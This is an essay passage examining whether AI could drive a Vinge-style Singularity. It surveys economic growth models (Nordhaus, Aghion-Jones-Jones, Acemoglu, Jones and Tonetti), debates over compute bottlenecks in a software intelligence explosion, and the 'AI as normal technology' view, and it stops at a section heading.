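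Chislenko criticized extrapolation more broadly in the 1998 discussion. He thought people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the latest curve. He remembered calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

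Vinge agreed, but he thought hardware deserved special attention because powerful computers were plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. If no such intelligence appeared, he expected people to find other things to be enthusiastic about, while progress continued "along circumscribed paths".

This reply is good but incomplete. A reason to expect a particular effect is better evidence than a steep trend line, and there was never a comparable argument that expansion into space would speed itself up. But the connection explains only why hardware matters, and Vinge's dates also required hardware to keep improving.

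### What a broken trend can show

The 1960 formula matched two thousand years of estimates and then more than three decades of new data before it failed completely. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue, especially when the forecast requires growth rates far beyond any observed.

The failure of the past growth trend is much weaker evidence about growth driven by machines. Population growth slowed because richer parents wanted fewer children, and this broke the link between more ideas and more people to have them. Machine researchers might restore the link, because a richer economy could build more of them. Economists have modelled that possibility, but the figures up to 2019 could not have tested it, because people still did the research.

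For decades after the discovery of radioactivity, physicists saw uranium decay at a steady rate. They could not have concluded from this that a chain reaction was impossible, or that one was coming. To find out, they had to measure how many neutrons each splitting atom released. The corresponding measurement for AI is r, the returns to research, and estimates of r for software still lie on both sides of the threshold.

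This defence also weakens the argument from economic history. If the slowdown since the 1970s doesn't count because machine researchers had not yet arrived, then the acceleration before it isn't evidence about machine researchers either. Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Roodman, describes a more modest argument from "ignorance", that growth has increased greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it might do so again. That is a fair reason not to rule out another increase, but not a reason to expect one by a particular date or from AI in particular.

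Hanson's version would also be hard to test in advance, because he would expect steady growth in 2026, as would someone who expects no change at all. In his illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, but the world's growth rate in 2040 is less than 0.4% above its usual level, so a normal 4% would become at most 4.016%. Within six years of the first noticeable effect, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

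## Do economists' growth models allow ever-faster growth?

The growth record comes from economies where people did the thinking, so economists have used models to study how machines might change growth. In his 1998 comment, Hanson argued that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, so world output jumps once. He saw no reason for output to grow faster afterwards.

Economists call a one-time jump in output a level effect, and a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect. Suppose output starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, reaching 149 after 20 years. If faster computers add 10% to output at the start, it reaches 163 instead. Output stays 10% higher than it would have been, but it still grows by 2% a year.

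Vinge could reply that he expected a long series of speed-ups that would add up to growth. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors do. He objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much change in growth.

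Finney answered that computers might affect growth only once the world had enough of them, and that it might not have reached that threshold yet. He expected their total computing power to pass that of all human brains within a few decades and eventually to be billions of times greater. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might rise by a similar factor. Hanson replied that even then the economy would perhaps double every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. That is 41% a year, about ten times the usual rate.

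Finney's argument works only if computers can replace human thinkers. If each computer needs a person to decide what it should work on, a billion times more computing power may add very little.

### How easily can machines replace people?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace workers with machines. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 1.25% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and the share of firms' spending that goes to machines rises. If firms use only 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, and that share falls.

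A standard formula with two equally important inputs shows how much this matters:

Y = (½M^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, M is machine input, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. One unit of each input together produces one unit of output. (If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches the square root of M × L.) In the table, labour stays at 1 while machine input increases.

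| Machine input | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | About 42,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/M + 1/L). As M grows, 1/M shrinks towards zero, so with L fixed at 1, output can never exceed 2. At an elasticity of 1.25, ρ is 0.2 and output has no ceiling. If M is 1,000, for example, M to the power 0.2 is 3.98, the average of 3.98 and 1 is 2.49, and output is 2.49 to the fifth power, or about 96.

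### Nordhaus's condition

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used this idea to work out when better computers would make the whole economy accelerate. He thought rapid progress in computing was not enough, because people cannot eat electronic output and producers also need labour, energy and materials. His model has two inputs, information capital (computers, software and the like) and labour, which stands for everything else. Its growth equation is

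output growth = a × (growth in machine quality + growth in number of machines) + (1 − a) × growth in labour

where a is the percentage by which output rises when machine input rises by 1%. In a competitive economy, a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of machines.

Suppose that machine quality rises by 10% a year, labour stays constant, and people invest a fixed share of output in new machines. If the elasticity is 1, a never changes. With a equal to one third, the economy settles at 5% growth a year. The number of machines then also grows by 5%, which together with the 10% rise in quality makes 15%, and a third of that is 5%. If the elasticity is below 1, a shrinks towards zero as machines become plentiful, and so does growth.

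If the elasticity is above 1, a rises towards 1. Output then depends almost entirely on machines, and each machine produces 10% more every year, so people can expand the stock of machines ever faster. For example, if they invest 20% of output, and a year's output is worth half the stock of machines, the stock grows by 10% a year (ignoring wear). About seven years later each machine produces twice as much, so the stock grows by 20% a year, and after another seven years by 40%. The improvement in quality adds 10 percentage points to output growth, which is therefore 20%, then 30%, then 50% a year. Growth has no upper limit, even though machine quality never improves by more than 10% a year.

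In Nordhaus's simulation, which uses an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds 200% a year after about 70 years. Wages also rise ever faster. With constant labour and this elasticity, they grow about four-fifths as fast as output, so workers become far richer while their share of income falls towards zero.

Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could cause a singularity by spending a growing share of their money on information. He imagined an economy that produces only information and handicrafts, where productivity rises quickly for information and slowly for handicrafts. If people readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper, total consumption eventually grows as fast as the output of information, but never faster. Unlimited acceleration requires machines to replace labour in production.

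This singularity is very different from Vinge's. Nobody in the model becomes more intelligent, inventors don't speed up, and growth stays fairly ordinary for decades before the singularity.

Hanson discussed an earlier draft in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted that four of the model's six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below 1. Nordhaus, in the 2017 draft, considered the evidence ambiguous because the elasticity was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below. Hanson didn't conclude that growth could never explode. He called the model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity", praised it as a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

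### Cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up a growing share. This is called Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argued that it could limit the effects of AI, because growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

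The formula with an elasticity of 0.5 shows how this happens. If machine input rises by 10% a year and labour stays fixed, output at first grows by 5% a year, because machines earn half of all income. After seven years machine input has doubled, but machines earn a third of income, so growth has fallen to 3.3%. After 24 years they earn about 9% and growth is 0.9%, so further improvements in machines add much less to output than they did at first.

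New automation can offset this. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the economy consists of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Suppose 100 workers start with 100 tasks, and machines take over half of the remaining tasks every 30 years. The workers then concentrate on 50 tasks, then 25, so the number of workers on each task keeps doubling. Growth holds steady, at 2% a year in their simulation. Machines end up doing almost all the tasks, yet their owners receive only about a third of income, because the remaining human tasks are scarce and expensive.

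This surprising result matters for the Singularity because it shows that an economy could come very close to full automation without growth accelerating. But the result is somewhat fragile, because the simulation leaves out all other technical progress, including better machines. Aghion and colleagues admit that growth would generally not be steady if they included it. They add that if automation proceeds too fast, machines' share of income can rise to 100%.

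### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways for growth to explode. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's simulation. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Roodman's model. They classify Vinge's 1993 essay as a Type II prediction, but this doesn't fit his later statements that nothing has to become infinite.

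A Type I explosion occurs if machines take over every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving. Labour then no longer limits output, even if the elasticity between tasks is below 1. Nordhaus makes the same point with aircraft, where cutting the number of pilots from two to one doubles productivity per pilot and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. He also thought Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, had missed this in 1965, when Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can but would not greatly accelerate productivity growth.

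A Type II explosion can occur if machines take over all research, even if people still make the goods. A larger economy can afford more research machines, whose discoveries make the economy larger still. In this model, growth explodes only if existing ideas help researchers find new ones. Thorstad argues that discoveries instead become harder to find as knowledge grows, which would rule out an explosion by this route.

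Full automation is not always necessary. If the elasticity is exactly 1, machines might need to do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. (Charles Jones later marked one step of the published proof as wrong. He credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct proof and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with an elegant one.)

The example closest to Vinge's Singularity divides work into thinking and physical tasks. An AI improves itself until its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Even this may have only a modest direct effect on output, because people still need food, houses and energy, which take physical work. Output also explodes if the AI can discover ways to make physical work vastly more productive. Aghion and colleagues include an equation that assumes it can, but they don't claim the equation is true.

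Economists also give reasons to doubt that growth can keep accelerating. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face a limit set by thermodynamics. If some essential process cannot improve much, it will hold back output however intelligent the machines are. Economists also describe a case in which faster invention removes the incentive to invent. Suppose every invention needs some human research to complete it, and its owner profits only until a better one replaces it. If replacements arrive almost immediately, nobody has a reason to pay for the human research, and growth tapers off. This problem depends on how inventors earn money, so a government could avoid it by paying for the research itself.

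### The case for explosive growth

In most growth models, investment can add machines but not workers. As the number of machines per worker rises, each additional machine adds less output, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. A machine that can do any job removes this limit, because investment can then add workers too.

Suppose a fully automated economy has machines worth 250 and produces 100 a year. Each year it invests 25 and 5% of the machines wear out, so the stock grows by 5%. If twice as many machines produced twice as much, growth would stay at 5%. But machines can also do research, and every machine can use the same discovery. If each doubling of the stock improves technology by 10%, the stock grows by 6% a year after one doubling and 21% after ten. Kremer linked population to ideas in the same way, with people in place of machines.

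In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for growth about ten times faster than today's. They found such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought nobody should be highly confident of it. Their case depends on machines being able to do nearly every essential job. A machine that outthinks everyone but cannot fix a pipe would not meet this condition, though it would count as superhuman by Vinge's definition.

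One objection is that people keep inventing new kinds of work, so by the time machines master the jobs of 2016, there may be new jobs that only people can do. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would also take over the work of automating jobs, and so could automate jobs faster than people invent them. He calls this highly speculative, but it shows why past waves of automation are an imperfect guide.

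Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the models instead of making a forecast. They find that AI could reduce growth or even make it negative, raise it permanently as the Industrial Revolution did, or cause either type of explosion. Standard economics therefore allows runaway growth, but it also allows nearly every other outcome, depending on what a modeller assumes about the machines.

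### The case for modest gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in 2024. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he expected firms to find it profitable to automate about 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14%, total productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the ten years.

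Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that this is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. They add that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate is low because his calculation has AI affecting only a small share of tasks. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved half their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. He took his figures from studies of early language models, and later models can do much more. His method measures only savings on existing work, so it leaves out discoveries that only a more capable machine could make. It is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of a new office tool, but it provides little evidence about Vinge's Singularity.

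Charles Jones's argument is more relevant because he allows machines to become extremely capable. He and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, call essential tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

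(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s and σ both equal to one half, this gives 2, the ceiling in the table above. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 2% at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti suppose that thinking work done by people accounts for a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and by half at 0.5. It would more than triple output at 0.75, and at 1 the gain would be infinite.

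The formula behind these figures holds the rest of the economy fixed, but the people who used to do the thinking work could now do something else. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, the number of workers there would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by about 48%, which is well over twice the original gain but still far from an explosion.

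### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti also built a model, based on American history since 1950, in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In their account, a firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

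The model's forecasts depend on how much faster machines improve than people, a gap the economists estimate at 3.6 percentage points a year for private business and 9.5 for the computer industry. If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

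The slow case is less reassuring than it looks. The model has a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If it is below 1 and some human tasks always remain but become a vanishing share of the total, growth settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

For private business, Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1% a year, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.8, the eventual rate would be 4%, and if it were slightly above 1, there would be no limit, but nobody can measure Φ that precisely.

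The historical data are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what the tool reported, their estimate for private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They mark the draft as preliminary, and other versions gave different results. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case, while the March draft gives just under 10%.

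Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls accelerating growth "distinctly possible", even though US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. He concludes that machines would have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth could accelerate, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from his article.

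### Why the forecasts differ so much

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor found much of Jones's reasoning sensible but disagrees about timing. He thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, so he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

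People can also confuse the elasticity of substitution between tasks with the elasticity between machines and workers within a task. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is the elasticity between tasks, and it means that one task is a poor replacement for another. For example, no number of architect's drawings can replace a roof. But within a single task, their model lets a machine replace a worker completely once it can do the job cheaply enough. A low elasticity between tasks therefore delays an explosion until machines can do nearly everything, but doesn't rule it out, as their computer case shows.

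This also limits what we can learn from past estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital. Those estimates come from periods when machines could do only some jobs, so firms often had to hire people however cheap machines became. The elasticity would rise if machines could do the remaining jobs too. Nordhaus's condition is sound, but we can't tell from today's value whether the economy will meet it later.

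These models count against the assumption that a superhuman mind would automatically transform the economy within months. In most of them, that transformation also requires machines that can do the physical work or discover how to make it far more productive.

| Model or estimate | Assumption that drives the result | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | Thinking speeds up once | One jump in output, then the old growth rate |
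| Nordhaus, elasticity below 1 | Machines cannot easily replace labour | Growth per person falls to zero |
| Nordhaus, elasticity of 1.25 | Machines replace labour easily and improve by 10% a year | Above 200% a year after about 70 years |
| Aghion and colleagues, gradual automation | Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Steady, at 2% a year in their example |
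| Aghion and colleagues, all production automated | No task needs people, and technology keeps improving | Rises without limit (Type I) |
| Aghion and colleagues, all research automated | Existing ideas help machines find new ones | Infinite output at a finite date (Type II) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | Machines can broadly replace human labour | About ten times today's rate is plausible |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects under 5% of tasks within ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year extra |
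| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Acemoglu's approach with different data choices | 0.7 points a year extra |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry | Nearly 10% a year by 2040; infinite income around 2060 if no task always needs people |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation happens earlier than Jones expects | At least 30% a year by 2040 |

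## What would slow a superhuman machine down?

Max More did not doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence, and he was willing to suppose that a far more intelligent mind might suddenly appear within a few decades. He still expected a surge rather than a Singularity, because that mind would have to act in a world of slower people, companies and physical processes.

A superhuman machine would have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, corporations and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed, it would also have to wait for somebody to build its designs. More gave the example of office computers, which businesses had used for decades. He thought the gains in productivity had become apparent only in the last few years, as companies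 reorganised their work around the machines.

More also argued that one superhuman mind, or even a few, would hardly speed up the economy. This is the weakest part of his case, since the owner of a superhuman program could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. The example of the office computer is stronger, but people had to learn to use office computers. A machine that could redesign a company's work by itself might need less time, though employees, customers and regulators would still have to accept the changes.

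Benford meant much the same thing by his "resistive term". He wrote that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from the rest of humanity. He also expected envy and outrage, so the superhuman minds would have to protect their physical necessities against the people they had left behind. They could command physical power only by dealing with those people.

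Vinge replied that such minds "would soon have their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. He added that some barriers people think are fixed may be misconceptions.

This reply depends on the word "soon", because a mind that wants its own power stations and chip factories must first have some built with existing machines, and probably by existing companies under existing laws. After that, most of the friction Benford describes would disappear. Vinge therefore answers the claim that people could hold such a mind back for ever, but not the claim that it would have to wait for those first facilities to be built.

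### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly made the point about experiments more forcefully in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasted this with an enthusiast's scenario in which the machine works out within hours how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

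Kelly called the belief behind such stories "thinkism", the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading the scientific literature, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against real cells, which don't speed up to match. He also claimed that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

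That last claim is too strong, since the 1982 proof about quantum copying that Nielsen cited needed no new experiments. AlphaFold gives some support to both sides. Its developers trained it on protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, so thinking alone would not have been enough. But once trained, it can predict another protein's shape far faster than a laboratory can measure it.

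### How much does faster thinking help?

Suppose a research project takes ten months, of which the scientists spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes two months, so it runs only five times faster. In general, if thinking takes a fraction f of the time, making it instantaneous multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − f).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking instantaneous | Thinking instantaneous and the rest twice as fast |
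|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 40 times |

Once thinking is very fast, further gains have to come from the rest of the project. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, suggests running each experiment faster and more efficiently, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. Laboratory robots already test large numbers of chemicals in parallel. A higher intelligence might also learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

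Running experiments in parallel helps only if they don't depend on one another. A large enough laboratory can finish twelve independent month-long experiments in a month. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take a year however many laboratories there are. A better scientist might see that only three of them matter, and finish in three months. But nobody can finish in less time than one experiment takes. A treatment meant to add decades to people's lives is the hardest case, because confirming that it works takes decades, although early signs might justify using it sooner.

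*Think Twice* also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers supposedly all appeared within six years. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, though it calls the figure subjective. The example is weaker than it looks, because engineers had working radar and had flown a jet aircraft before the war began. Still, governments did greatly speed up research by spending more on it and employing more scientists. Machines could provide many more researchers, but, as More pointed out, somebody would have to pay for the equipment.

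### Why AI research needs computers as well as ideas

Experiments could slow a superhuman machine down even in AI research, where they run on computers instead of living cells. Researchers often cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a neural network will improve it. They have to train one network with the change and another without it, then compare the two. Each test uses computing power, and a result from a small network may not hold for a large one.

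*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of the models it released and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory gained a million machine researchers but no new computers, it would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Some models of an intelligence explosion, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leave this constraint out.

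Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu investigated how serious it is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They wanted to know whether extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each firm's computing per employee with the relative prices of labour and computing:

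ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research computing, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage, r is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for scarce computing, so an explosion remains possible. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits progress however many researchers there are, unless ideas become easier to find as knowledge grows, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

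They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured computing directly, σ was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing. They then counted how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of the largest models, because larger models may need larger tests. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers don't help unless they can also run more experiments.

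Both estimates come from the same price history. Suppose the price of computing halves while the amount the largest models need grows eightfold. A full-sized experiment then costs four times as much as before. If firms spend a growing share of their money on computing, they seem to be replacing people with something that has become cheaper. But if we count experiments instead, the same firms are spending a growing share on something that has become more expensive, so they seem unable to do without it.

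The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. They say their robustness checks gave similar results, but one that calculates computing prices differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below the threshold of 1 but too close to rule out a value above it. Both researchers later worked with Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive.

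### Smaller and better experiments

The most detailed reply to the computing objection is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. Davidson starts with the standard formula for two equally important inputs and considers how fast AI software could improve if the number of researchers became unlimited but the stock of computers stayed the same.

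| Elasticity between labour and computing | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's speed |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Epoch AI had cited an elasticity estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would put the limit at about six times today's speed. Davidson finds any limit below tenfold implausible, and thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

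His main reason is that AI researchers have options that a washing-machine factory does not. They can test ideas on smaller networks, stop unpromising experiments early and think harder about which ones to run. Better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If it halves the computing for a given network, the same computers can run twice as many tests of it. The factory estimates also come from small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones.

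A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better software does not increase their number. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so fewer full-sized experiments are possible now than ten years ago, yet progress in AI software has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strict version of the bottleneck argument. But companies also acquired far more computers and researchers over those years, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if the supply of computers stopped growing.

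There is also some evidence against relying on small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report a finding that better training methods have brought gains of about 1.5 times a year in small models and 2.5 times in the largest. Some improvements may therefore be invisible in a small test. To show how this could stop progress, they give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the system's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing used to train it. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 raises C from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect without more computers. A more hopeful explanation for the finding is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year. In that case, they might find other methods if the growth stopped.

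Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will improve AI within a year as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing would. Simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggest that AI progress over one year could easily be more than three times as fast as recently, and perhaps more than ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in methods. The paper warns that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". Even people who take a software explosion seriously expect a shortage of computers to matter in its later stages.

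### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan extended the argument for delay to the whole economy. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

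Narayanan argues that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, he uses coding as an example. Researchers invent a language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, and people then adopt the product and adapt to it. A high score for the model does not show that the product is useful. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that nobody can speed up the later stages simply by buying more chips. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan said the transformation will take decades because so many bottlenecks separate capability from impact.

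Early evidence from businesses fits this view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, but they were mostly describing the effects of systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

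In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. A more important criticism is that Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the case that matters most. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes their view that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so unlike More and Kelly, they do not accept for the sake of argument that a mind like the one Vinge predicted will exist.

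Narayanan has since clarified the limits of the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference in July, he called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by AI that improves itself. Vinge's Singularity would be such a discontinuity, so the framework is a forecast of what happens without one, not evidence that one cannot happen. But Narayanan also said that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, which does conflict with a hard takeoff.

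In 1998, Vinge expected slow adoption to give way to an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technologies would be so much better and so easy to install that even firms with huge investments in the old ones would have to switch. This describes AI software better than it describes electricity, which required new wiring and new factories. A company can start using a new model on the day of its release, though it may not get much benefit from it.

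### Does more code mean more progress?

Programming is a good place to look for such benefits, because AI is already very good at it and programmers adopted it early. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People report smaller productivity gains, of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about four times among Anthropic's engineers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

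Part of the gap may come from the work that surrounds coding. Suppose coding takes half the time needed to release a program, and it becomes eight times as fast while nothing else changes. The number of releases then rises by only about 78%, because other work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and checking that it is safe to release, still takes as long as before.

The reported figures are only a rough guide, because they cover different groups of people, who may misjudge how much faster they work. More lines of code can also mean longer programs rather than more useful ones. Still, the arithmetic shows how a large gain at one stage of production can shrink before it reaches users. The later stages may not always need people, since a more capable machine might do the testing too.

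### Would the delays last?

Some obstacles only postpone an acceleration, while others slow it. If improvements follow the hyperbolic curve x = 1/(1 − 0.02t), they reach infinity in year 50. If people take ten years to adopt each one, the effects on society follow the same curve ten years later, rising just as steeply and reaching infinity in year 60. A resistive term like Benford's changes the shape of the curve and can make growth level off.

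Most of More's obstacles seem to be of the first kind. Companies that have reorganised their work around machines do not have to start over, and companies that refuse to reorganise may lose business to them. Political resistance could last longer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This opposition is close to the outrage Benford predicted, and it will matter as long as people have the power to refuse.

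Bottlenecks could end an acceleration in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when machines can improve only part of a system. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model. If machines make one a thousand times more efficient but cannot improve the other, the whole system becomes almost twice as efficient and then stops improving. Progress would resume if machines learned to improve the second process, or if companies bought more computers.

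The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by about 3.3 times a year, so a limit set by computing power would keep rising. Progress would then depend on how fast companies could build chips and power stations, which takes much longer than changing software. Revenue from better AI could pay for more of them, and better AI might eventually help build them faster. The processes in living cells that Kelly describes are harder to speed up. Medical research might therefore still involve some waiting even after machines had taken over all the thinking, but this would not hold back mathematics or software.

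These delays count most against Vinge's hard takeoff. Nobody can build a chip factory or change the law in a hundred hours, so the whole takeoff would have to run on computers that already exist. A soft takeoff over ten or twenty years would leave time for both.

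## What signs would show it coming, and have they appeared?

A takeoff that lasted years would affect jobs, wages, investment and research before it was complete. In 1993 and 1998, Vinge listed the symptoms he expected, and Nordhaus later proposed statistical tests. Most of the evidence on both comes from the United States, which publishes detailed economic records and is home to several leading AI companies.

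### Vinge's symptoms

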